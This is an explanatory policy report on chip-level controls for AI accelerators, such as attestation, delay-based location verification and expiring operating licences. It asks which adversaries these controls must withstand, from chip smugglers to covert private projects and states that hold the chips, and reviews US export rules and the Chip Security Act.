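# Which adversary must an AI chip control withstand? Covert private projects and states that hold the chips

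## What is a chip-level control, and why is its owner the attacker?

An AI accelerator is a computer chip that does the arithmetic of machine learning, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers, much faster than a general-purpose processor can. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia sells for data centres. One of them, the H100, has 80 billion transistors. Developers of the most capable AI systems link thousands of such chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of more than 100,000 H100s. According to the paper, governments took an interest in chips rather than the other ingredients of AI because a chip is a physical object that one party can keep from another, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it round the world.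 A handful of firms also dominate chip production, with Nvidia in design, TSMC in manufacturing and ASML in chipmaking machines. High-end data-centre chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them can leave nearly all other electronics alone.

### From the sale to the use

An export control is a rule about sale and shipment. The seller needs a government export licence before sending a controlled chip to certain countries or customers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules. It has widened them for advanced chips since October 2022, with some reversals.

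A check at the moment of sale doesn't control where a chip goes next or who uses it remotely. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that smugglers usually use a shell company in a third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China, sometimes 10,000 GPUs at a time, and then disappears. Chips can also be used from across a border without being moved. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips in the mid-2020s, but they apparently could rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere.

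A control on use governs who may run a chip after delivery, where, and for what. BIS introduced a control of this kind in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs an export licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A later change of use counts as a new transfer, so chips already installed abroad can need an authorisation they did not need on arrival. It is unclear whether BIS has the statutory power to impose these requirements. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that the export regulations did not cover providing computational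 capacity.

The new rule would be hard to enforce even if the courts upheld all of it. BIS relies mainly on paperwork: exporters must learn who their customers' customers are, and if a data centre cannot supply that information, there is a presumption against the sale. These records depend on the honesty of the people who keep them. That has led to interest in chip-level controls, which are mechanisms in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software it loads on starting) or its enclosure that report or limit where the chip is used, who uses it or what it is used for.

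### The main mechanisms

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. The digital signature relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key produces signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them but cannot feasibly forge one. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version in which the chip uses its own private key to sign facts about itself, such as the oldest firmware version it will still accept, and the manufacturer keeps a register of the public keys. A regulator can then confirm remotely that a particular chip has received an update, but can trust the statement only as long as the chip's private key stays secret.

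Location verification builds on attestation. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the server sends its signal came from at most 1,500 kilometres away (an illustrative figure that ignores processing time and network detours). Delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is. Nvidia has developed a feature of this kind, and TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that it uses the confidential-computing functions of the company's newer GPUs. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chipmakers to track where their advanced processors are.

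Operating licences stop a chip as well as report on it. An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which the chip does not work. It is different from the export licence that a seller gets from BIS. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares it to the product key that unlocks proprietary software. CNAS intended it for cases where the owner turns out to have acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement, or refuses to take part in a legally required verification process. Much of the literature calls the scheme "offline licensing" because the chip needs no internet connection. Its owner can request a licence by email and carry the file to the chip.

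An off-switch is a control that disables a chip. The obvious design, a shutdown command, fails in the case that matters, because nobody can reliably send a signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no network connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a dead man's switch. The chip runs only if it has recently received approval, so the authoriser switches it off by not renewing that approval.

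### One licence, from request to halt

Suppose an operator in a foreign data centre turns on a machine built to Petrie's 2025 design. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks. They all run the same check independently, so following one shows how the cycle works.

1. At power-on the block's usage allowance is zero, and the part of the chip's ordinary logic that the block controls does not run.
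2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for use once only. A tiny circuit that exploits electrical noise produces it, at a length of 128 bits.
3. The chip exports the nonce, and the operator forwards it to the authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of states under a treaty.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its authorisation key, the secret key that it guards in its own facilities, and sends the licence back through the operator.
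5. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid and matches the nonce, the block raises its allowance by a fixed amount.
6. Each operation that the block permits takes one from the allowance. At zero the block halts its share of the logic, and the chip needs a new licence.

The nonce is there to defeat the cheapest form of cheating, which is to record one good licence and play it back for ever. Tomorrow's nonce will be different, and yesterday's licence does not fit it. Petrie puts the chance that a nonce matches any earlier approved licence at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. (The inputs he lists, a million chips with a thousand blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, multiply to about 3.65 trillion earlier licences and not the 36 trillion he uses, so the chance is smaller still.)

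The amount of work each licence allows is a compromise. Petrie suggests that a licence stay valid for days, which gives an operator time to restore a broken connection or send the data by another route. But a thief who takes a chip just after renewal and keeps it powered can use it until the allowance runs out.

The later design was a response to Petrie's 2024 proposal, which aimed for something manufacturers could deliver sooner. Petrie put the whole mechanism into a firmware update so that chips already sold could receive it. Each licence named one chip, carried a serial number and granted a quantity of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. His example granted 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second is a little under eight days of running (own arithmetic). The chip remembered the highest serial number it had used and rejected any that was not higher.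 Petrie read Nvidia's public documentation as suggesting that the H100 already had the required features, chiefly a check that the manufacturer had signed the firmware and a guard against reinstalling older versions. He guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

He acknowledged that without changes to the hardware, a physical attack could defeat the scheme, though he thought such attacks might need expensive equipment and might be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. He was particularly worried about memory, because an owner who can restore a chip's record to an earlier state can use the same licence twice. In 2024, he proposed a fresh random request as a fallback for chips that lacked protected memory. By 2025 it had become the main design, and he had moved the check from firmware into circuits spread across the chip, because he thought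 a sophisticated attacker would target a single point of failure.

### The owner as the attacker

Most chip security protects the person who bought the chip. Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that CNAS (2024) considers highly reliable, deters thieves by allowing only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. The owner and the manufacturer want the same thing, and the attacker is a third party who must first get access to the device.

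With an operating licence, the suspected attacker is the chip's owner. He already has the chip, so he doesn't have to break in to reach it. He controls its power supply and temperature, and he can open the package. If he has bought several thousand chips, he can ruin some of them to learn how the rest work. He has no deadline, although the chip loses value as newer ones appear. Every message between the chip and the authoriser passes through equipment he controls, which is why Petrie treats everything outside the security block as untrusted. The authoriser may not know which country the chip is in.

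The owner's target depends on the mechanism. Attestation and location verification rely on a secret key inside the chip, and an owner who extracts it can use any machine to produce statements that look truthful. Petrie's main licence check stores only a public key on the chip, so the owner must remove or fool the checking circuit without breaking the logic that depends on it.

Consumer devices already face this problem. CNAS mentions the mechanisms that keep unauthorised applications off iPhones and the security hardware that some multiplayer games use to prevent cheating. In both cases, the person holding the device may be the attacker. Few players would pay for a semiconductor laboratory to defeat a game's security hardware, but the owner of a data centre with billions of dollars' worth of accelerators might pay for one to defeat a chip's controls.

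The closest commercial technology to a chip-level control is confidential computing. A cloud customer runs a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a walled-off part of the processor that encrypts the customer's data and keeps other software on the machine, including the cloud company's own, from reading it. TEEs were not designed to stop physical attacks, which limits their use as a foundation for chip-level controls even though they partly distrust the machine's operator. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) states that current products assume the manufacturer is honest and people with physical access to the hardware will not attack it. CNAS likewise found that commercial versions of these technologies were not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. When university researchers reported a physical attack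 on Intel's server processors in October 2025, Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that attacks of this type remained outside the scope of its protection.

That choice is defensible for a cloud company, because it locks its buildings and would lose its customers if they caught it tampering with their machines. But if a chip has been smuggled, or a hostile government has seized it, the same choice removes the protection the regulator needs.

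### Naming the attacker

A threat model is a statement of who may attack a system, what they want, what they can do and what they will risk. Without one, "tamper-proof" means nothing, because a sealed enclosure that keeps out a reseller with a workshop may be opened by a national laboratory in a week. The attacker's aim matters as much as his skill. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, so a specialist who spends months opening a single chip has not defeated the design. The same feat would be a disaster for a bank card or a military radio. Petrie also requires that nobody be able to use the security blocks to shut down legitimate owners' chips or leak their data.

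O'Gara and colleagues ask for protection against well-resourced actors, "potentially up to and including state-level actors". That range is too wide for a designer to estimate the cost of defending against all of it at once. Petrie divides it in two. His primary threat actor is a well-funded body outside any government, for instance a clandestine project with $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise, which wants to unlock chips at scale without being noticed. His "ambitious" threat model is a state that possesses the chips and tries to unlock them openly. Such a state may also have helped design or manufacture the chips, may know of cryptographic weaknesses that it has kept secret, and may already have the tools and staff for elaborate physical attacks.

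Petrie describes the two adversaries in only a few lines. He offers the billion dollars as an example, without deriving it, and sets no budget for the state. The adversaries also differ in more than money. Unlike a government that has announced what it is doing, the clandestine project has to hide its purchases and staff, and it has reason to fear that an inspector will find a drilled enclosure. The assumption that the manufacturer is honest may also fail against a state, whereas a project that buys finished chips ordinarily couldn't interfere with how they were made. Petrie doesn't say which attacks and countermeasures apply to which adversary, although some countermeasures, such as taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes, are useful mainly against an attacker who was involved in making the chip.

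## How do you specify the adversary?

Petrie's two short descriptions omit most of what a designer needs to know. A full specification covers ten attributes of the adversary: its goal, the number of chips it needs, its money, its time, its physical access to the chips, its skill, its part in designing or making them, its secret knowledge, its tolerance of detection and its tolerance of ruined chips. CNAS follows computer security convention in using "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, malicious or not, including a company that wants to evade a regulation.

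When the adversary isn't specified, requirements tend to become absolute. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", required that there be no technically viable way to get round a chip's checks, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering. No engineer can test a chip against that requirement, because it sets no limit on the attacker's means. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) developed the same idea, in which a trusted processor monitors an accelerator from inside a protective enclosure. It required only that getting round the guarantee not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. To apply that condition, a designer has to know what each actor would gain, what it can spend and what it fears.

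### The goal and the number of chips

The first thing to specify is the attacker's goal, because it largely determines how many chips he must defeat. An attacker who wants a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, may need to succeed only once, because he can then run the copied model on other machines. An owner who wants to escape an operating licence gains only the use of the chips he unlocks. Petrie and Aarne compare defeating a single device to steal sensitive data with defeating thousands or millions of accelerators to escape a licence.

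A laboratory attack that takes one team two months per chip would suit a weight thief well, but a licence evader would need about 1,700 such teams to open 10,000 chips within a year (own arithmetic, assuming that teams don't get faster with practice).

The goal also determines whether the chip's owner is an ally or an adversary. In weight theft, the owner is usually the victim and can rebuild the whole site to keep the thief out. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes facilities built for this purpose, with one-way data links, limited connectivity and fixed software. A regulator who suspects the owner can't rely on any of these precautions.

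The number of chips an adversary must compromise depends on its goal. If every chip has its own secret key, an owner who wants to report false locations for 10,000 chips must extract 10,000 keys or find a flaw that all the chips share. A saboteur may not need to compromise any chips, since destroying every copy of the authorisation keys would, as Petrie notes, permanently disable the chips that depend on them.

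Petrie doesn't explain why his security goal starts at 10,000 chips. Two training runs from 2024 that Petrie and Aarne describe give a sense of the scale. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model over 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a variant with slower links between chips. So a control that failed on 5,000 chips would still meet Petrie's goal, even though the owner of those chips would have more than twice as many as DeepSeek used.

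A project with fewer chips can also do the same work by running them for longer. DeepSeek's run took about 115,000 chip-days. Ten thousand similar chips could do that work in under 12 days, and 1,000 could do it in about four months (own arithmetic, assuming that the work divides perfectly). A better specification would start from the workload the regulator wants to prevent and the date by which it would matter, and derive the number of chips from those.

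### Means and access

Money should mean the attacker's budget for this operation rather than its total wealth, because a rich state that cares little about a particular batch of chips may spend less on them than a determined private group.

An adversary has limited time to develop a useful attack, because accelerators go out of date. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor is launched. An attack that takes six years to perfect would probably come too late to help a leading AI project.

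An adversary's physical access can range from renting a chip through a cloud provider to keeping it in their own laboratory. This is separate from whether the adversary helped make the chip. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* points out that users must trust a chip's physical construction whether or not its manufacturer is honest. A skilled owner may be able to open a chip even if it was made honestly, and a dishonest manufacturer can hide a flaw in a chip that nobody ever opens.

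Skill includes tools as well as people. Secret knowledge means an unpublished weakness in the chip, its firmware or the cryptography. Petrie mentions secret cryptographic knowledge only for states, but private groups can have secret knowledge too. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company evading domestic rules might buy information about a firmware flaw.

The more ruined chips an attacker can tolerate, the less reliable the attack has to be. An attacker who needs 10,000 working chips must start with 20,000 if the attack destroys half of the chips it is used on, and with 100,000 if it destroys nine in ten (own arithmetic). A crude method that would bankrupt a small buyer might therefore be good enough for someone who already holds a large stock.

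### Covert and overt

A covert adversary breaks the rules only where it expects not to be detected. The concept comes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises their condition for deterrence: the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, must exceed the expected gain from cheating. If cheating would bring in $500 million and discovery would cost $5 billion, a detection probability above 10% is enough (own figures). An overt adversary does not mind being detected, so a higher chance of detection does not deter it.

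Detection also depends on how many chips the attacker has to alter, so the same inspection can deter large-scale licence evasion but do little to deter someone who needs one device. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and an inspector examines 50 at random. The inspector has about a 99.5% chance of finding an altered chip if the owner has altered 10,000, but a 0.05% chance if the owner has altered only one (own arithmetic, assuming that the owner cannot withhold altered chips and the inspector recognises every one he examines).

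Real owners can improve their odds. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a developer could tamper with a few devices and report them as lost, or use a firmware flaw that could have an innocent explanation. They expect such a scheme to involve only a few trusted employees, because of the risk of whistleblowers. But larger groups can sometimes keep a secret. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped cars pass tests they should have failed.

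Whether the adversary is covert or overt affects the choice of enclosure. Petrie and Aarne propose tamper-evident enclosures against covert adversaries and tamper-responsive enclosures, which permanently disable the accelerator, against overt ones. CNAS likewise says tamper evidence may be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible.

A smuggler who badly wants to avoid discovery may still drill into his chips, because an inspector who found his warehouse would already have found the offence. He needs to hide where the chips are, but he doesn't care about marks on the casing. A specification therefore has to include who might detect what, and what would happen to the attacker afterwards, not just "low tolerance of detection".

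### The published schemes

Several authors have sorted adversaries into categories, each by a different criterion. CNAS names contexts by how adversarial they are. Petrie and Aarne describe four scenarios based on the purpose of the control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts attackers into three tiers, mainly by who they are.

The most detailed scale of adversary resources is RAND's five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5, devised in 2024 to describe operations that might steal model weights rather than defeat chip controls. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions and applies them to the theft of research ideas. The budgets below are upper limits for one operation.

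| Scheme | Category | Who attacks | Resources | Does the attacker mind detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Minimally adversarial | Anyone evading the control | – | – |
| | Covertly adversarial | Anyone evading the control | – | Yes |
| | Openly adversarial | Anyone evading the control | – | No |
| Petrie and Aarne | Domestic oversight | AI developer | A few trusted employees | Yes |
| | Treaty verification | State | Possibly hundreds of staff | Yes |
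| | Treaty enforcement | State | Possibly thousands of experts, if it acts openly | Either |
| | Protection of AI systems | Outsider or rogue employee | One device may be enough | Not specified |
| Ansari | Tier 1 | Commercial actor | Mostly firmware and software attacks | Not specified |
| | Tier 2 | Well-resourced non-state actor | Commercially available tools for selective physical attacks | Not specified |
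| | Tier 3 | State | Specialised semiconductor laboratories | Assumed to |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | OC1 | Amateur | 1 person, several days, $1,000 | Not part of the scale |
| | OC2 | Professional opportunist | 1 person, several weeks, $10,000 | Not part of the scale |
| | OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 people, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Not part of the scale |
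| | OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institution | 100 people, a year, $10 million, state support | Not part of the scale |
| | OC5 | Top state, on a top priority | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion, state infrastructure built over decades | Not part of the scale |

The OC levels are useful because they give designers specific numbers to argue with, but they fit chip controls badly. RAND deliberately combined funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into a single scale on which each level includes all the abilities of the levels below. Petrie's clandestine project has the budget of OC5 but lacks the intelligence services and legal cover that come with it, so no level describes it. The OC5 budget is also a hundred times the OC4 budget, and a private project with $100 million would fall between them.

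The starting point also differs, because the owner of a licensed chip already has physical access to it, whereas outside attackers at OC1 to OC3 begin with no access to the organisation that holds the weights and spend much of their effort getting in. RAND's experts also agreed much less about what attackers can do at OC4 and OC5 than at the lower levels, and designers of chip controls worry most about attackers with OC4 or OC5 resources.

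Ansari designed his tiers for hardware controls and gives more attention to physical attacks. For commercial and other non-state actors, he wants circumvention to cost more than compliance. For states, he wants tampering to leave evidence that can be found later, as in international nuclear inspections. That standard is reasonable for a state that wants to be thought compliant, but if a state has announced that it will no longer comply, inspectors learn nothing new from the evidence. Ansari assigns each type of attacker a single attitude to detection, so his tiers include no suitable defence against such a state.

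Two older engineering scales have similar gaps. In 1991 IBM engineers divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders with specialised training and tools, and funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists. Both of Petrie's adversaries are funded organisations, so the scale puts them in the same class.

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, rates attacks rather than attackers. An evaluator gives an attack points for the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access it needs, and the total shows how capable an attacker would have to be. For smart cards, evaluators score finding an attack separately from repeating it. This is useful for chip controls, because an attacker may spend a year learning to open one chip and then have thousands more to open. But the score doesn't measure whether the attacker needs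 thousands of chips or minds being caught.

### Two separate axes

An adversary can be a state or a non-state actor, and it can act covertly or overtly. Petrie's two adversaries differ in both respects, which makes it easy to treat the two distinctions as one, but separating them gives four combinations.

| | Covert | Overt |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-state** | Petrie's primary adversary: a clandestine project with $1 billion | *Left out:* a private group beyond the reach of inspectors and courts |
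| **State** | *Left out:* a government that cheats while claiming to comply | Petrie's "ambitious" adversary: a government that openly tries to unlock its chips |

The covert state appears in Petrie and Aarne's treaty verification scenario. This government may have helped design the chip and may know of secret weaknesses, but it still has to get past inspectors and foreign intelligence services. The regulator would want both tamper-evident enclosures and checks for supply-chain compromise. Someone who planned only for Petrie's two adversaries might buy the enclosures for the private project and the supply-chain checks for the open state, without asking whether they work together. A hidden flaw that opens the chip without marking the enclosure would defeat the inspection.

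An overt non-state attacker might be a company in a country whose government refuses to enforce the rules. It could belong to Ansari's second tier, well-resourced private actors in permissive jurisdictions. Such a company probably couldn't influence the factory or call on national cryptanalysts, so expensive precautions against those threats would be unnecessary. Tamper evidence wouldn't help either. The control would have to disable the chip when the company attacked it, or make each chip too expensive to unlock.

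An adversary can also move from one cell to another. A government might secretly study its chips for two years while still admitting inspectors, then openly renounce the agreement with its methods for defeating the control ready. A control meant to enforce future promises has to withstand both stages. A private project may also stop hiding once it gains a government's protection, even if its budget and staff haven't changed.

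The grid is still only a summary. "State" covers both countries with advanced chip factories and countries that import all their processors. That difference may matter more to a designer than the difference between a small state and a rich company.

### Two specifications in full

Petrie gives some of the ten attributes for each of his adversaries. The entries marked "assumed" below fill in the rest. These assumptions are starting points for a design discussion, and a regulator with better intelligence on an adversary should change them.

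The covert private project:

- Goal: to train a large AI model on chips for which it has no operating licences (the training is assumed; Petrie says only that it wants to unlock chips at scale).
- Chips needed: 10,000 in working order, the bottom of Petrie's range.
- Money: $1 billion, Petrie's example, which must also pay for the chips (assumed).
- Time: two years to develop the attack and apply it (assumed), so that the chips are still worth using.
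- Physical access: full possession, although inspectors may ask to examine a sample (assumed).
- Skill: considerable hardware expertise, with commercially available or rented laboratory equipment (equipment assumed).
- Part in design or manufacture: none, since it buys finished chips (assumed).
- Secret knowledge: no private cryptographic breakthrough, but possibly a firmware flaw bought from someone else (assumed).
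- Tolerance of detection: very low, because discovery of the purchases, the staff or the altered chips would end the project (the consequence is assumed).
- Tolerance of ruined chips: one in five, so it acquires 12,500 (assumed).

The state that openly holds the chips:

- Goal: to carry out the same training after rejecting the authoriser's right to refuse a licence (assumed).
- Chips needed: 10,000 in working order, from a stock of 100,000 already in the country (stock assumed).
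- Money: no fixed limit, so a designer should test budgets well above $1 billion (assumed).
- Time: one year (assumed), because the state wants the computing power while it still confers an advantage.
- Physical access: complete, with no inspections (the absence of inspections is assumed).
- Skill: existing specialists and equipment for sophisticated physical attacks.
- Part in design or manufacture: possible, so the designer should test one version of the state that had a part and one that only imported the chips.
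- Secret knowledge: possible weaknesses in the cryptography that nobody else has published.
- Tolerance of detection: complete as far as tampering is concerned. Other governments may retaliate, but the state has accepted that risk by acting openly (assumed).
- Tolerance of ruined chips: nine in ten, which would still leave it with 10,000 (assumed).

Suppose a test laboratory finds an attack that takes six months to apply to a whole stock of chips and destroys half of them. The control would meet Petrie's goal against the private project, which would end up with 6,250 working chips, but fail against the state, which would end up with 50,000.

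## Which adversary do the controls of 2026 assume?

Neither specification describes the smugglers who appear in press investigations and American prosecutions. They resell working chips under false paperwork and need no laboratory, because an H100 runs as well in Shenzhen as in Singapore. The controls that Congress, BIS and Nvidia worked on in 2026 mostly address this weaker adversary.

### What the smugglers did

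Nobody has a good count of smuggled chips because BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress explains in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Most of the available figures come from journalists. According to Transformer, the Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion secretly reached China in three months. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report on a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months.

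The Russian deal works out at about $37,500 a chip. At that price, the $1 billion reported by the Financial Times would buy roughly 27,000 chips (own calculation; the number would be lower if the chips were newer and more expensive). Plain resale may therefore have moved more chips in one quarter than the 10,000 at which Petrie's security goal starts.

American prosecutions suggest a trade of similar or larger size, though the values are allegations. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips to China, according to a congressional committee's release that Asianet Newsable reported. The release also describes a November 2025 indictment over chips that allegedly went through Thailand and Malaysia. TRT World mentions charges against China-linked rings over an attempt to move more than $160 million worth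 of Nvidia processors.

Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He said the problem lay among the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers. The company still disputes the scale of the smuggling. Infobae reports that in early October Nvidia said the diversion found by authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

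In one large case, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, after inspectors could not check some shipments. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and both Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

The deceptions in these accounts involve labels, companies and inspectors, and none of the accounts mentions a smuggler who altered a chip. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recounts a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre. After the installed chips had fooled the inspectors, he shipped them to China. CNAS estimates that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or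 days to set up online, while investigators can need years to expose it. Front companies can fool manufacturers too. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used them to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC.

The reseller therefore differs from Petrie's clandestine project in nearly every attribute. It wants to profit from resale, so it will spend no more on an attack than that profit can cover. It has shown no hardware skill. It can afford to ruin few chips, because it has paid for each one and needs to sell them. It fears detection much less once the chips have crossed the border and the buyer has paid, because by then the shell company no longer exists.

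These cases are weak evidence of how smugglers would respond to locked chips, because no smuggler has needed to open a chip so far. The final buyer may also have far better engineers than the reseller, and would have a reason to use them if the chips arrived locked.

### How a delay gives a location

The leading technical control against the reseller is delay-based location verification, in which a trusted server times a chip's signed reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows five each way, which puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner with a direct radio link could keep the chip nearly 1,500 kilometres away and still reply in the same time, because radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

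Suppose a company claims that its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, about 300 kilometres from a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur. A reply from Johor through fibre takes at least 3 milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there takes at least 25 milliseconds. A regulator who accepts anything under 10 milliseconds leaves an honest owner some room for winding cables and slow equipment, and still catches a company that has smuggled the chips to Shenzhen (own figures, using straight-line distances).

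The method is less useful near borders. If a chip were on the permitted side, 100 kilometres from the border, with the server beside it, it would have to answer within a millisecond to prove which side it was on. Processing time also makes the location less precise, because every millisecond the chip spends computing its signature adds 100 kilometres to the radius within which it might be (own arithmetic).

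*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged that locating a chip by signal delay is less exact than satellite positioning but much harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. Transformer notes that satellite signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

The timing locates whichever machine holds the chip's identity key, so a small computer in Johor with a copied key could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The method therefore assumes that the key never leaves the chip, that the chip signs only fresh requests, and that the manufacturer's register correctly matches keys to chips. A reseller who peels off labels is unlikely to break those assumptions, but university researchers have already demonstrated physical attacks on commercial confidential-computing hardware.

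A simpler way to defeat the check is to keep the chip disconnected from the server. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timed replies reveal little during shipping and warehousing, before anyone has installed the chips. This gap matters because smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to Transformer. IAPS suggests using timed replies as a first alarm, then sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, including with AI-generated footage.

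### What Congress would require

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a condition of export. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026.

The committee's text leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. It covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and it counts periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site as a "chip security mechanism" (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes site inspections, written company declarations and signals from the chip itself as options. Commerce could therefore carry out the law without any chip-level control.

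Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects to the word "periodic" because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice for this reason. The objection is a good one. The smuggler with 2,400 chips passed an inspection by having the chips in place when the inspectors came, so a single visit, even a surprise one, might not have caught him. Repeated surprise visits would have had a better chance.

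The bill anticipates tampering. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to write a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence that someone tried to disable or deceive the mechanism. But the passages Rehman quotes do not specify how skilled or well funded an attacker a mechanism must withstand. They call for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible at enactment. A chipmaker could meet that standard with a mechanism that a competent laboratory would defeat.

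Stronger mechanisms could take much longer, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and, if it found them appropriate, up to two more to require them. Those four years are slightly longer than Petrie and Aarne's highest estimate of how long a generation of chips stays useful for the most advanced AI development after its successor appears.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Huizenga had drafted a similar requirement as an amendment in August 2025, which the House Rules Committee (2025) published. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this time the leaders of both chambers agreed to include the measure, and that Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3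 December. Eastland says the measure would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

Even the strictest version would only locate chips, and Infobae notes that it would not disable them. If a front company unplugged 10,000 chips and shipped them over a weekend, the regulator would eventually notice that they had stopped responding to location requests. It could bar the same people from buying more, if it could work out who they were, but the chips would keep working for their new owner. An overt state could ignore the requests, since it would have no reason to hide where its chips were.

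Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before going online. This is in effect the operating licence that Petrie and CNAS describe.

His bill would also bring in a more capable adversary. A buyer in China has no reason to open a chip that has no lock. If the chip needs a licence, the buyer must defeat the check to use it, and a group that has paid for 10,000 chips can afford specialists. Congress would then need to design for an adversary much closer to Petrie's clandestine project, and the smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026 offer almost no evidence about how such a group would perform.

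### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already sells part of what the Act would require. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The customer installs a software agent that collects data from the chips. According to TRT World, the location feature uses delays in communication with Nvidia's servers to locate a chip, and Nvidia first offered it as an option. When Reuters asked, Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

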